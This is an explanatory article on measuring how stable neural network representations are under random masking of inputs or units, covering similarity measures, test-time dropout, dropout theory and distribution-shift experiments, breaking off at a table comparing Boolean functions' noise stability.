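# Stability of neural network representations under random masking as a measure of feature robustness

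## What is masked and how stability is measured

Masking stability measures how little a neural network's internal activity changes when a researcher hides a random part of its input or switches off a random part of the network. It can help show whether the network relies on a few pieces of evidence or many. Some researchers take a high score as a sign that the network will keep working on data unlike its training data. Others think a high score can mean several things, some of them undesirable.

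To measure stability, a researcher might divide a photograph into 100 square patches, run it through an image classifier and record the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer, such as the second-to-last. The researcher then hides 50 of the patches at random, runs the picture again and records the new vector, repeating this with a new random choice each time. There are about 10²⁹ ways to hide 50 patches out of 100, so in practice researchers sample a few dozen or a few hundred. If the vector changes very little across these runs, the network is stable under this masking, for this image, at this layer.

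Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, ran almost this experiment on a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by rebuilding images from a small visible fraction of their patches. They made 100 randomly masked versions of a single image. The network's vectors for these versions pointed in nearly the same direction and had nearly the same length, between 92.4 and 95.4 in one example. Direction and length did differ between images, which matters because a network that gave every image the same vector would also be perfectly stable under masking.

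### Inputs, units and training

The recorded vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Each coordinate is a unit, meaning a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of whiskers, that the network computes and can use for its prediction. A single unit or many units together may represent it. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, instead call each unit of the second-to-last layer a feature, so by their definition a feature cannot be spread over many units.

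A mask is a random vector of zeros and ones, with one entry for each part, and the keep probability q is the chance that each part is kept. There are two common ways to draw a mask. The random masking in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) blackens each patch independently, so the number of hidden patches varies. With 100 patches and q = 0.5, it averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The method in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), which trains a detector of fake faces, hides a fixed 30 percent, or 59 of 196 patches. Fixing the number removes one source of noise but makes the entries very slightly dependent, since hiding one patch makes the others a little more likely to be kept. Methods also differ in whether they replace a hidden patch with black, replace it with an average colour, or have the network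 skip it, and this choice alone can change the stability score.

Masking units applies the same operation inside the network: multiplying the representation by the mask, entry by entry, sets the switched-off units to zero. This is dropout with a dropout rate of 1 − q. Most implementations also divide the remaining activations by q to keep each unit's expected value unchanged.

A representation can be stable when units are masked but not when input patches are masked, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a classifier recognises a brand from a logo that fits inside one patch, and a thousand units all encode the logo. Switching off half the units does little harm, but hiding half the patches removes the logo half the time. If the evidence is instead spread across the whole image and a single unit encodes it, hiding half the patches does little harm, but switching off half the units destroys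 the prediction half the time.

Both kinds of masking are also used as training methods. Dropout was originally one. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) recounts that zeroing a random fraction of activations at every training step discourages units from depending on particular other units. Masked autoencoders usually train with 75 percent of the patches hidden. A stability measurement applies masks after training, when the network's weights are fixed. Training on masked inputs still affects the result, because the network has already learned to process them.

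Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, compared representations of whole images with representations of the same images after hiding 10 to 90 percent of the patches, at every block of the network. The two stayed highly similar in networks trained by masking, but not in a network trained on labels or in MoCo v3, which learns by matching differently cropped and recoloured versions of an image. The gap was widest when most of the image was hidden. Further training on labels lowered the masked networks' similarity scores, though they stayed above those of networks trained from scratch. The score therefore partly reflects the training objective.

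Measured stability also depends on which vector one records. A vision transformer computes one vector per patch and usually a "class token" that summarises the image. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CODI* that in one widely used family of these networks, the class token attends mostly to a few informative patches, such as an animal's eyes or mouth, while errors in labelling the image region by region fall mainly on the patches it attends to little. Shrivastava and colleagues recorded the average of the patch vectors, whose stability score may differ from that of the class token.

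### Comparing the vectors

The most direct score is the mean cosine similarity between the representation of the whole input, h(x), and the representations under K masks:

$$S_{\cos}(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\langle h(x),\,h(m_k\odot x)\rangle}{\|h(x)\|\;\|h(m_k\odot x)\|}$$

Here m_k ⊙ x is the input with the k-th mask applied. A value of 1 means that the direction never changes, and 0 means that the masked vectors are on average at right angles to the original. Shrivastava and colleagues used this cosine in a harsher test than random masking, in which they hid the patches the network attended to most. The average cosine was 0.852 with half the patches hidden and 0.665 with 90 percent hidden. Their random-mask experiment compared the masked versions with one another, which is an easier test to pass because all 100 versions could agree and still differ from the original.

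Cosine similarity ignores length. A more serious problem is that unrelated images need not score near zero. Suppose every representation is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and an image-specific vector of length 1, with all these vectors at right angles to one another. Two unrelated images then have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, so a masking score of 0.99 would not be evidence of stability. An easy remedy is to report the cosine between different images alongside the masking score.

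Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, works on a whole dataset at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing layers and networks, and Kong and Zhang used it for masking. Stack the representations of n whole images as the rows of a matrix X and those of the same images after masking as the rows of Y, and subtract each column's mean. Then

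$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^{2}}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the overlap between two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, that record how similar each image is to every other. CKA is therefore high when masking preserves the pattern of which images resemble which. It runs from 0 to 1.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index that would ignore rotations and uniform rescaling, because such differences between two networks trained from different random starts can be unimportant. Ignoring them can be misleading, however, when comparing one network's masked and unmasked states. If masking turned every vector into its opposite, CKA would be 1, even though the cosine would be −1 and a classifier reading the vectors would get almost everything wrong. The cosine can also miss a change that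 CKA detects. In the example with the large common vector, if masking scrambles the image-specific parts, the cosine stays at 0.99, while CKA, which subtracts the mean, drops to near zero given enough images.

CKA also gives most of its weight to the strongest directions in the representation. If X and Y share the same directions and differ only in their strengths, λᵢ and μᵢ, the formula reduces to

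$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2\mu_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i^4}}$$

and a direction with a tenth of the strength carries a ten-thousandth of the weight. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed how much this can hide. They took the last layer of the language model BERT and deleted its principal components (its independent directions of variation), weakest first, until each measure registered a larger change than the difference between two networks trained from different random seeds. CKA crossed that line only when 97 percent of the components were gone. By then a simple classifier reading the representation had fallen from 80 percent accuracy to 63, where guessing gives 50. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures the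 remaining gap, crossed it at about 85 percent. A third measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation, crossed it at about 55 percent, but it overreacted to the random seed: it rated the seventh layers of two differently seeded networks as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

Chance also inflates CKA. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved that the expected score for two unrelated representations is above zero and grows with the ratio of the number of units d to the number of images n. For representations that vary equally in all directions, the chance score is roughly r/(1 + r), where r = d/n. With 768 units, a common layer width, that is about 0.43 on 1,000 images and 0.07 on 10,000. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores should be lower, but interpreting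 a CKA of 0.5 still requires knowing the chance score. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by shuffling the rows of one matrix, which for masking means pairing each whole image with a masked version of some other image.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating or rescaling features can lower raw CKA even when two networks compute exactly the same function. This is another weakness of CKA in a debate about redundancy, because the score depends on how many copies of a feature there are, whether or not the copies contribute to the computation.

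The broadest comparison of such measures gives little reason to settle on one. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared 24 of them on six tests with known or constructed answers. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on vision models and eleventh on networks for graph data. In one test, they trained groups of networks on data in which an artificial cue predicted the label to varying degrees, then checked whether each measure could sort the networks into those groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network and 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where the best measure scored 0.64. A claim that a representation "did not change" should therefore specify the measure used and ideally include a second measure that misses different kinds of change.

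### Repeated runs and the spread of outputs

Instead of comparing representations, one can watch the output. The standard procedure is test-time dropout, often called Monte Carlo dropout. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, so that the network's answers under different masks carry information about its uncertainty. One runs the same input K times, each time with a new mask over the units, and records the probability p_k that the network gives to its chosen answer. The two summaries are

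$$\bar p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k,\qquad v=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

A small variance v means that the output is stable under masking. The variance does not measure any shift that all the masks produce in common, or whether the answer is right.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared the two summaries, mean and variance, with K = 30. The model answered questions drawn half from its training source and half from unfamiliar ones, and could decline when its confidence was low. At 80 percent accuracy, it could answer 57.5 percent of the questions with the mean as the confidence score, 48.2 percent with the plain probability from a single run without dropout, and 24.5 percent with low variance. Stability alone was the worst of the three scores, probably because an answer to which the network consistently gives a probability of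 0.05 has a tiny variance and so counts as confident.

If single runs have standard deviation σ, the mean of K independent runs has standard error σ/√K, which is 0.18σ for 30 masks and 0.10σ for 100. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many masks. The variance is harder to estimate. For roughly normal outputs its relative error is about √(2/(K − 1)), or 26 percent with 30 masks and 14 percent with 100, so 30 masks on one image are too few to distinguish two networks whose variances differ by a fifth. For a dataset average over N images, the squared error is τ²/N + σ²/(NK), where τ is the spread between images, and beyond a modest K, adding images reduces the error more than adding masks. Each input requires K full runs, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number needed is often higher than for more elaborate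 methods.

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, applied the procedure to 19 small language models, with 100 runs each, on true-or-false versions of a factual "memory" task and a commonsense "reasoning" task. When they raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.6 throughout, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.533 on memory but stayed near chance on reasoning (0.492 and 0.497). They suggest that reasoning may rest on distributed, redundant representations that survive the masking. The results do not support this, because accuracy that is already at chance would not be expected to fall even if the masking destroyed those representations.

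Their main index of stability, the standard deviation of accuracy from run to run, has a similar problem. One model, ALBERT, scored 0.489 with dropout, with a standard deviation of 0.034. Tossing a coin for each of the 200 test items would give a standard deviation of 0.035. A model that answered "true" every time would be no more accurate, but its standard deviation would be zero. The index also misses changes that cancel out. For example, two runs can each get 150 of the 200 items right but disagree on 100 of the 200.

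Last comes the curve of accuracy against the fraction masked,

$$A(\rho)=\Pr\big[\text{the top answer on } m\odot x \text{ is correct}\big],\qquad \rho=1-q$$

which is probably closest to what a user of the network cares about. Shrivastava and colleagues drew one while hiding the most-attended patches first. Accuracy stayed high until half of them were gone, fell sharply beyond 60 percent and was still 60.8 percent with 90 percent hidden. Such a curve ignores everything that leaves the top answer in place, so a representation can drift right up to a decision boundary while the curve stays flat. It needs the chance level drawn in, for the reason that the reasoning task makes plain. Some researchers also track whether the gradient, the direction in which a small change of input would move the output most, survives masking.

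### Three things called robustness

Shrivastava and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that the representation changes little under perturbation. On that definition stability is robustness, and there is nothing left to test. The word has at least three other uses. They are easiest to compare for a two-class problem with labels y = ±1 and a feature f whose sign should match the label. A feature is robust in each sense if the corresponding quantity stays well above zero:

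$$\begin{aligned}\text{missing parts:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\,[\,y\,f(m\odot x)\,]\\ \text{distribution shift:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\\ \text{worst case:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

Robustness to missing parts is averaged over random masks on familiar data D. Robustness to distribution shift is measured on new data D′ that differ from the training data, with nothing masked. Worst-case robustness, the definition that Springer and colleagues adopt, lets an adversary pick the most damaging change δ within a small budget ε. Unlike masking stability, all three depend on the label. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) accordingly treat an unchanging representation as necessary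 but not sufficient for robustness.

Their experiments also indicate how much an average can differ from a worst case. They searched for altered images that one network represented almost exactly like the originals, then used CKA to compare a second network's representations of the original and altered images. When the search accepted any such altered image, the similarity was 0.605. When they steered it towards changes that disturbed the second network, the similarity fell to 0.085. For networks trained to resist worst-case perturbations, the figures were 0.934 and 0.096. Stability under random masking is also an average over changes not chosen for the damage they do, although the alterations in these experiments were not masks.

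Tests of distribution shift in image recognition rely heavily on three variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the objects, which change their texture. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, so it also tests distribution shift, although the A stands for "adversarial". After further training on labels, the masked autoencoder from the opening experiment stayed above 75 percent accuracy on many of the ImageNet-C corruptions but performed poorly on the other two sets.

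A high masking-stability score does not show why the representation changed little, and researchers disagree about the reason. The network may use distributed features, with many parts each contributing a little, so that the effective number of parts is large and no random loss matters much. It may compute a simple function that varies slowly with its input, regardless of how the features are arranged. It may depend on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label only in the training data, which recurs in so many patches that a random mask almost never removes every copy. Or the network may have learned to tolerate the gaps, or the gaps may cover little that it uses.

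## The case that stable representations are distributed and robust

The idea that stability comes from distributed features is the oldest of these explanations, and it began as an argument about training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), from Geoffrey Hinton's group, introduced dropout at a rate of 0.5. Its purpose was to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit helps only when particular other units are present. Suppose one unit overshoots and a second learns to subtract the excess, so that together they produce the right answer. Dropout often removes the first unit and leaves the second, whose subtraction then makes the answer worse, so gradient descent weakens the arrangement. The units that keep their influence are those that improve the answer whichever other units are present.

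Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compared this with sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well together and so favours genes that work with many partners. They also compared it with conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people are probably a better way to cause havoc than one plot of fifty. For example, if each conspirator independently has a 90% chance of playing their part correctly, the plot of fifty succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while on average about six of the ten small plots succeed. They granted that a big conspiracy can work well if it is rehearsed enough and conditions do not change.

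That last remark includes a claim about distribution shift, but the experiments used standard benchmarks, where the test data come from the same source as the training data. Dropout improved accuracy on all of them, which supports the claim about overfitting but doesn't test the one about distribution shift.

They examined co-adaptation most directly by comparing two small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. The two reconstructed new digits about equally well. Individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful without dropout, but with it they detected edges, strokes and spots. Activity was also sparser with dropout. Few units were highly active, and the average activation was about 0.7, compared with about 2.0 without dropout. This is in slight tension with the idea that dropout spreads evidence over many units, since fewer strongly active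 units may mean that fewer carry information about any given digit. The comparison does not settle whether dropout spreads evidence, because it shows how active the units are, not how much each contributes to the output.

A network could also become robust to dropout by holding many copies of each unit. Srivastava and colleagues expected training to avoid this because repeating a message is an inefficient way to protect it against noise, and the same units could carry several different cues instead. Whether they were right matters because a hundred copies of one feature can be as stable under masking as a hundred different features, but only the different features offer protection when a distribution shift makes one of them useless.

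### The effective number of parts

How much stability should distributed evidence produce? The calculation is short if the output is a sum, S = c₁ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the contribution of one part. The part might be a unit, in which case cᵢ is its activation times its weight in the final layer. With independent mask entries mᵢ and the usual division by q, the masked output Ŝ has this mean and variance:

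$$\hat S=\frac1q\sum_i m_i c_i,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat S]=S,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat S)=\frac{1}{q^2}\sum_i q(1-q)\,c_i^2=\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i c_i^2$$

The variance follows because each mask entry has variance q(1 − q) and the variances of independent terms add. Dividing by S² gives the relative variance:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat S)}{S^2}=\frac{1-q}{q\,N},\qquad N=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

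N is the effective number of parts, which equals n if n parts contribute equally and 1 if one part contributes everything. With half the parts masked, the relative standard deviation of the output is 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 equal parts, 0.5 for four and 1 for a single part. N falls quickly when contributions are uneven. If one part contributes 50 and fifty others contribute 1 each, N is only 3.9, so the output is about as unstable as a sum of four equal parts.

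The effective number of parts, N, can never exceed the actual number, so a sum that is stable under masking must rest on many contributions. This is the strongest argument for the distributed reading. Researchers can also use the formula to estimate N from the measured variation. For example, a relative standard deviation of 0.2 at q = 0.5 implies 25 effective parts. The formula predicts that this value will triple when q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so measuring at both values of q gives a rough check on whether the output behaves like a sum.

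A representation can be unstable without being concentrated. For example, contributions of +3 and −2 sum to 1 and their squares sum to 13, so N is 1/13 and the relative standard deviation at q = 0.5 is √13, or about 3.6, compared with 1 for a single part. Evidence that cancels looks highly unstable however many parts carry it, and classifiers routinely combine evidence for and against a label.

Some details of the measurement also matter more than one might expect. Any constant that the network adds to every output has to be subtracted first, because no mask touches it and it makes the output look steadier than it is. The way of drawing masks matters too. If the number of hidden parts is fixed, the relative variance becomes

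$$\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\frac1N-\frac1n\right)$$

which is zero for equal parts. Two researchers could thus test the same sum of 100 equal parts, both hiding half on average, and get relative standard deviations of 0.1 and 0. Finally, it is no use masking the units of a layer and then recording that same layer. The cosine between a representation and its masked version is close to √q for almost any layer with many active units, or 0.71 with half of them off, whatever the units represent. The recording has to come from further on, where contributions from different units combine.

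The parts of a real network interact, so the network is not a sum of them. Noise stability is the more general tool for such functions. It is the expected product of a function's values on an input and on a randomly corrupted copy, and it allows a different interpretation of the same scores.

### What training with masks rewards

The same variance appears when dropout is part of training. Take a linear regression that predicts y as Σwᵢxᵢ, and apply dropout to its inputs. An expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, so

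$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\Big(y-\frac1q\sum_i m_iw_ix_i\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(y-\sum_i w_ix_i\Big)^2+\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

Srivastava and colleagues derived this result for a whole dataset, where it is equivalent to ridge regression (a penalty on squared weights) with a heavier penalty on the weights of inputs that take large values. The second term is the variance from the previous calculation, with cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. For a given non-zero prediction, lowering the penalty is therefore equivalent to raising N.

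Suppose ten inputs are identical. Ordinary least squares fits equally well with a weight of 1 on one copy or 0.1 on each, but spreading the weight cuts the dropout penalty to a tenth. Redundancy also increases the total weight. If each copy equals the target and q = 0.5, a single input gets a weight of 1/2, while ten copies get a combined weight of 10/11. So dropout favours a cue that occurs many times over an equally good cue that occurs once, whether or not a researcher would want the model to use the repeated cue.

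The case for robustness depends on features that differ, so a more informative example uses two different inputs. The label is +1 or −1. The first input equals the label, and the second equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Least squares gives all the weight to the first input, since the second adds no information. *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) gives a closed-form solution for the dropout weights, which are 3/7 and 1/7 in this example at q = 0.5. If a shift sets the first input to zero, the least-squares model always outputs zero. The dropout model can still use the second input, and if the noise is Gaussian, it gets the sign right 84 percent of the time.

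Raising the dropout rate strengthens the effect. At q = 0.1 the second weight is 0.47 of the first, up from a third, and as the dropout rate approaches 1, each weight becomes proportional to the weight its input would get in a regression on that input alone. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* similarly describes naive Bayes, a classifier that trains on each input separately and then combines the results, as an extreme case of dropout.

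A result similar to the linear one holds for a simple network. In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) multiplied each input by random noise with mean 1 and variance κ², which corresponds to (1 − q)/q. They proved that, apart from an error term, the expected loss is the loss of a smoothed version of the network plus a penalty on the squared contributions of the inputs. Training then converges quickly, down to a floor set by the noise level. The convergence proof uses a very wide network whose features barely change during training, so it provides little evidence about whether masking leads a network to learn new redundant features, which the distributed reading requires.

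The results for classification are more complicated. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) found that dropout in logistic regression approximates a squared-weight penalty that favours rare but useful features. A feature incurs no penalty on examples where it is zero, so a rare feature can take a large weight. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) studied the exact penalty and found behaviour that the approximation misses. If a classifier uses only one feature, the penalty never exceeds (1 − q) ln 2, however large the weight. When the mask removes that feature, the classifier gives both classes equal probability, for a loss of ln 2. But if two features push the prediction in opposite directions on some example, scaling up both weights makes the penalty grow without limit.

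Helmbold and Long turned this into a case where dropout wrongly picks the concentrated solution. The correct label is always +1. One feature is right 90 percent of the time. The others are individually weaker, but on every example exactly one more of them votes for the correct label than against it, so their majority vote is never wrong. With more than 125 features and half of them dropped at a time, dropout training relies on the single good feature and errs at least 10 percent of the time. Training with a mild penalty on squared weights instead finds the majority vote. Dropout fails here because the vote is extremely unstable under masking, even though it is as widely distributed as a solution can be. With 125 voters, its effective number of parts is N = 1/125, so masking half of them gives a relative standard deviation of about 11.

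When features agree, the dropout penalty encourages spreading weight across them. For k agreeing features with large weights, the penalty approaches (1 − q)ᵏ ln 2, which is the log loss of an even guess times the probability that all k features are dropped. At q = 0.5, that is 0.35 for one feature, 0.17 for two and less than 0.001 for ten. Dropout therefore seems to favor having many pieces of evidence that agree, rather than distributed evidence in general.

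Treating dropout as a penalty explains deep networks less well. In *Dropout Versus Weight Decay for Deep Networks*, Helmbold and Long (2016) showed that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth, while the penalty on squared weights grows only polynomially. They also described data that a network fits under one penalty but not the other. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) point out that the standard derivation averages the loss over all masks, but training draws a new mask at each step. They note that earlier experiments found an additional effect of this randomness.

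*Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (Maass and Chizat, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to this case. A ResNet adds the output of each block of units to a running vector. In the scaling they study, each of M units in each of L layers contributes a share of about 1/(LM), so switching off a random fraction barely changes the total. Maass and Chizat proved that as depth grows with the dropout rate fixed, training with dropout approaches the same path as training with every unit on and parts of the gradient update masked. For independent masks, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/L + 1/√(LM), and the dropout penalty vanishes in the limit.

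N is already so large in such a network that a penalty proportional to 1/N has almost no effect. If dropout helps there, it probably does so for some reason other than spreading the evidence. A large network may therefore also be stable under unit masks simply because it is large. The theorem's smoothness assumptions exclude the standard two-layer block, although Maass and Chizat expect the result to extend to it. The theorem also requires masks that vary independently across layers or across the units within a layer.

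Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found that dropout can also help by bringing the gradient from each small batch of images closer to the gradient for the whole dataset during roughly the first thousand training steps. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, dropout throughout training lowered accuracy from 73.9 to 67.9 percent, while dropout only at the start raised it to 74.3 percent. An accuracy gain from dropout is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless one also examines the features.

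Networks can also be trained for stability directly. In *R-Drop*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran every training example through the network twice, with different units switched off each time, and penalised disagreement between the two outputs. BERT's average score on eight language-understanding tasks rose from 82.85 to 84.06, and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.93 to 89.73. These are real gains, but they were measured on ordinary benchmarks, so like the original dropout results they provide little evidence about performance under distribution shift.

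### From masks to distribution shift

Inferring robustness to shifts from robustness to masks is easiest to defend when the shift itself resembles a mask. Blanchet and colleagues made this precise for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. They considered an adversary who multiplies each input by its own random factor. The factors are independent, average 1 and lie between 0 and 1/q. Because the loss is convex, the adversary does the most damage by setting each factor to 0 with probability 1 − q and to 1/q otherwise, which is dropout noise. Minimising the dropout loss is therefore the best defence, and the average loss under any such perturbation cannot exceed the dropout loss on the training data. Blanchet and colleagues also extended the result to dropout on the hidden units of certain networks with one hidden layer.

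This does guarantee robustness, but only in a narrow set of cases. It doesn't cover an input that goes blank for every new example, because that input's factor averages 0, even though dropout happened to help in that case in the two-input example. It also doesn't cover a cue that reverses its meaning, which would need a negative factor, or several cues that fail together, because the factors must be independent.

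In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) give a less formal argument about ordinary distribution shifts. They say that gradient descent keeps a feature only if it reduces the training error beyond what all the other features already achieve, and they call such features strongly relevant. Weakly relevant features, such as the noisy input in the example above, help when added to some subsets of the existing features but not to the full set. Training normally discards them, although some would be useful on different data.

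Dropout can lead a network to retain weakly relevant features, because each mask leaves a random subset of features in which a weakly relevant one may be needed. Small subsets require a very high dropout rate. Zhang and Bottou hope that some of the retained features will also help after a distribution shift, and they treat this as a question for experiment.

When they trained a network this way from the start on one of their datasets, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50 percent hurt accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. They therefore used networks that had already learned many features from ImageNet, and applied dropout only during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts such a network to a new task. The masks switched off 90 percent of the units in the second-to-last layer, leaving about 205 of the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50. In a residual network, that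 layer collects contributions from all the earlier blocks, so one mask there limits access to all of them. Because the mask keeps or removes all the blocks' contributions to a unit together, the theorem of Maass and Chizat does not appear to apply.

The experiments used four image collections, each divided into four domains that share the same labels. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, Office-Home shows everyday objects in four styles, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations. Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned on three domains and tested on the fourth, using each domain as the test domain in turn. They chose settings such as the learning rate using only accuracy on held-out images from the three training domains. Each ensemble discussed below averages the outputs of copies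 of the network saved at different points in a single fine-tuning run.

| Accuracy on the unseen domain (%) | ResNet-50: plain | ensemble | 90% dropout | ViT-L: plain | ensemble | 90% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| Office-Home | 71.4 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| PACS | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 51.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 45.8 |
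| Average | 72.0 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 71.4 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. Of the eight comparisons with plain fine-tuning, only Office-Home with ViT-L, a large vision transformer, shows no improvement. The ResNet gains also do not seem to come from a lucky choice of settings, because on every dataset the lower quartile of the dropout results was above the upper quartile of each alternative. Ensembles of networks trained with large dropout did only slightly better, at 74.6.

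Zhang and Bottou repeated the ResNet experiment with a network pre-trained on the same ImageNet pictures but with much less random alteration of them, which should leave it with fewer features to draw on. Large dropout then raised the average only from 70.0 to 70.6, as one would expect if dropout brings out existing features but cannot create new ones. The original network's richer pre-training raised the average by two points on its own, as much as large dropout added on top of it.

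The results for different dropout rates are more ambiguous. The argument from small subsets explains why a high rate might help, but a rate of 50 percent, which Hinton's group would have considered normal, already raised the average to 73.3, about two thirds of the full gain. At 95 percent the average fell back to 73.5, with a drop of 1.6 points on Terra Incognita.

Ordinary regularisation could also account for some of the improvement. Zhang and Bottou liken large dropout to a penalty on squared weights, and in the linear formula a 90 percent rate makes that penalty nine times as large as a 50 percent rate does. In their main comparison, they tried only small values of the usual squared-weight penalty, so the results do not separate the benefit of retaining extra features from that of a stronger penalty. Making the last layer learn ten times faster, without masks, raised the average to 72.7.

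The experiments show that training with masks improved accuracy after a shift, but not that a stability score predicts that accuracy. Zhang and Bottou compared training methods by accuracy and did not report how stable each network was or how many effective parts its outputs had. Comparing stability across the methods would not have shown that the score predicts accuracy either, because training with masks tends to raise the score by itself. A fairer test would take networks trained in the same way, score each on familiar data, and check whether the more stable ones lose less accuracy when the data change.

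## The case that stability measures simplicity, not spread

Even if more stable networks turned out to lose less accuracy when the data change, distributed evidence would be only one possible reason. A network's output can also stay stable because the network computes a simple function, one that combines only a few inputs at a time. Mathematicians have long studied this kind of simplicity in functions of many yes-or-no inputs, where the most stable function is also the most concentrated, since it copies a single input and ignores the rest.

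### Functions as sums of products

Take n independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. There is exactly one way to write a function f of these inputs as a weighted sum of products:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs, and the coefficient of the empty set is the average of f. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The products are uncorrelated, so the squared coefficients add up to the average of f², which is 1 if f outputs only ±1. The squared coefficients measure how much of f comes from single inputs, how much from products of pairs, and so on.

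The influence of an input measures how much the output depends on it. If x^{⊕i} is x with the i-th input flipped, then

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x^{\oplus i})-f(x)\big)^2\Big]=\sum_{S:\,i\in S}\hat f(S)^2,\qquad I[f]=\sum_i \mathrm{Inf}_i[f]=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2$$

For ±1 outputs, an input's influence is the chance that flipping it changes the output. The total influence, I[f], is the average number of inputs whose flip would change the output, also called the average sensitivity.

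Noise stability disturbs all the inputs at once. Make a copy y of x in which each input keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise gets a fresh random value. Half of the fresh values match the old ones, so at ρ = 0.9 about 5 percent of the inputs flip. The correlation between xᵢ and yᵢ is ρ, and that between a product of |S| inputs and its noisy copy is ρ^|S|. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(y)]=\sum_S \rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2$$

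*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes noise as a low-pass filter that barely weakens the part of f that depends on single inputs but nearly erases the part that depends on products of many inputs.

This is a form of masking that replaces the hidden inputs with random values. Masking with zeros gives the same formula, with the keep probability q in place of ρ, if the function is still the same sum of products when some inputs are zero. A real network may respond to zeros differently, so the theory is only a guide to masking experiments.

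### Copying one input beats a vote

Three functions show how stability and spread come apart.

| Function | Influence of each input used | Average sensitivity | Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 | Output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one input | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Majority vote of 1,001 inputs | 0.025 | 25 | 0.71 | 86% |
| Parity (product) of ten inputs | 1 | 10 | 0.35 | 67% |

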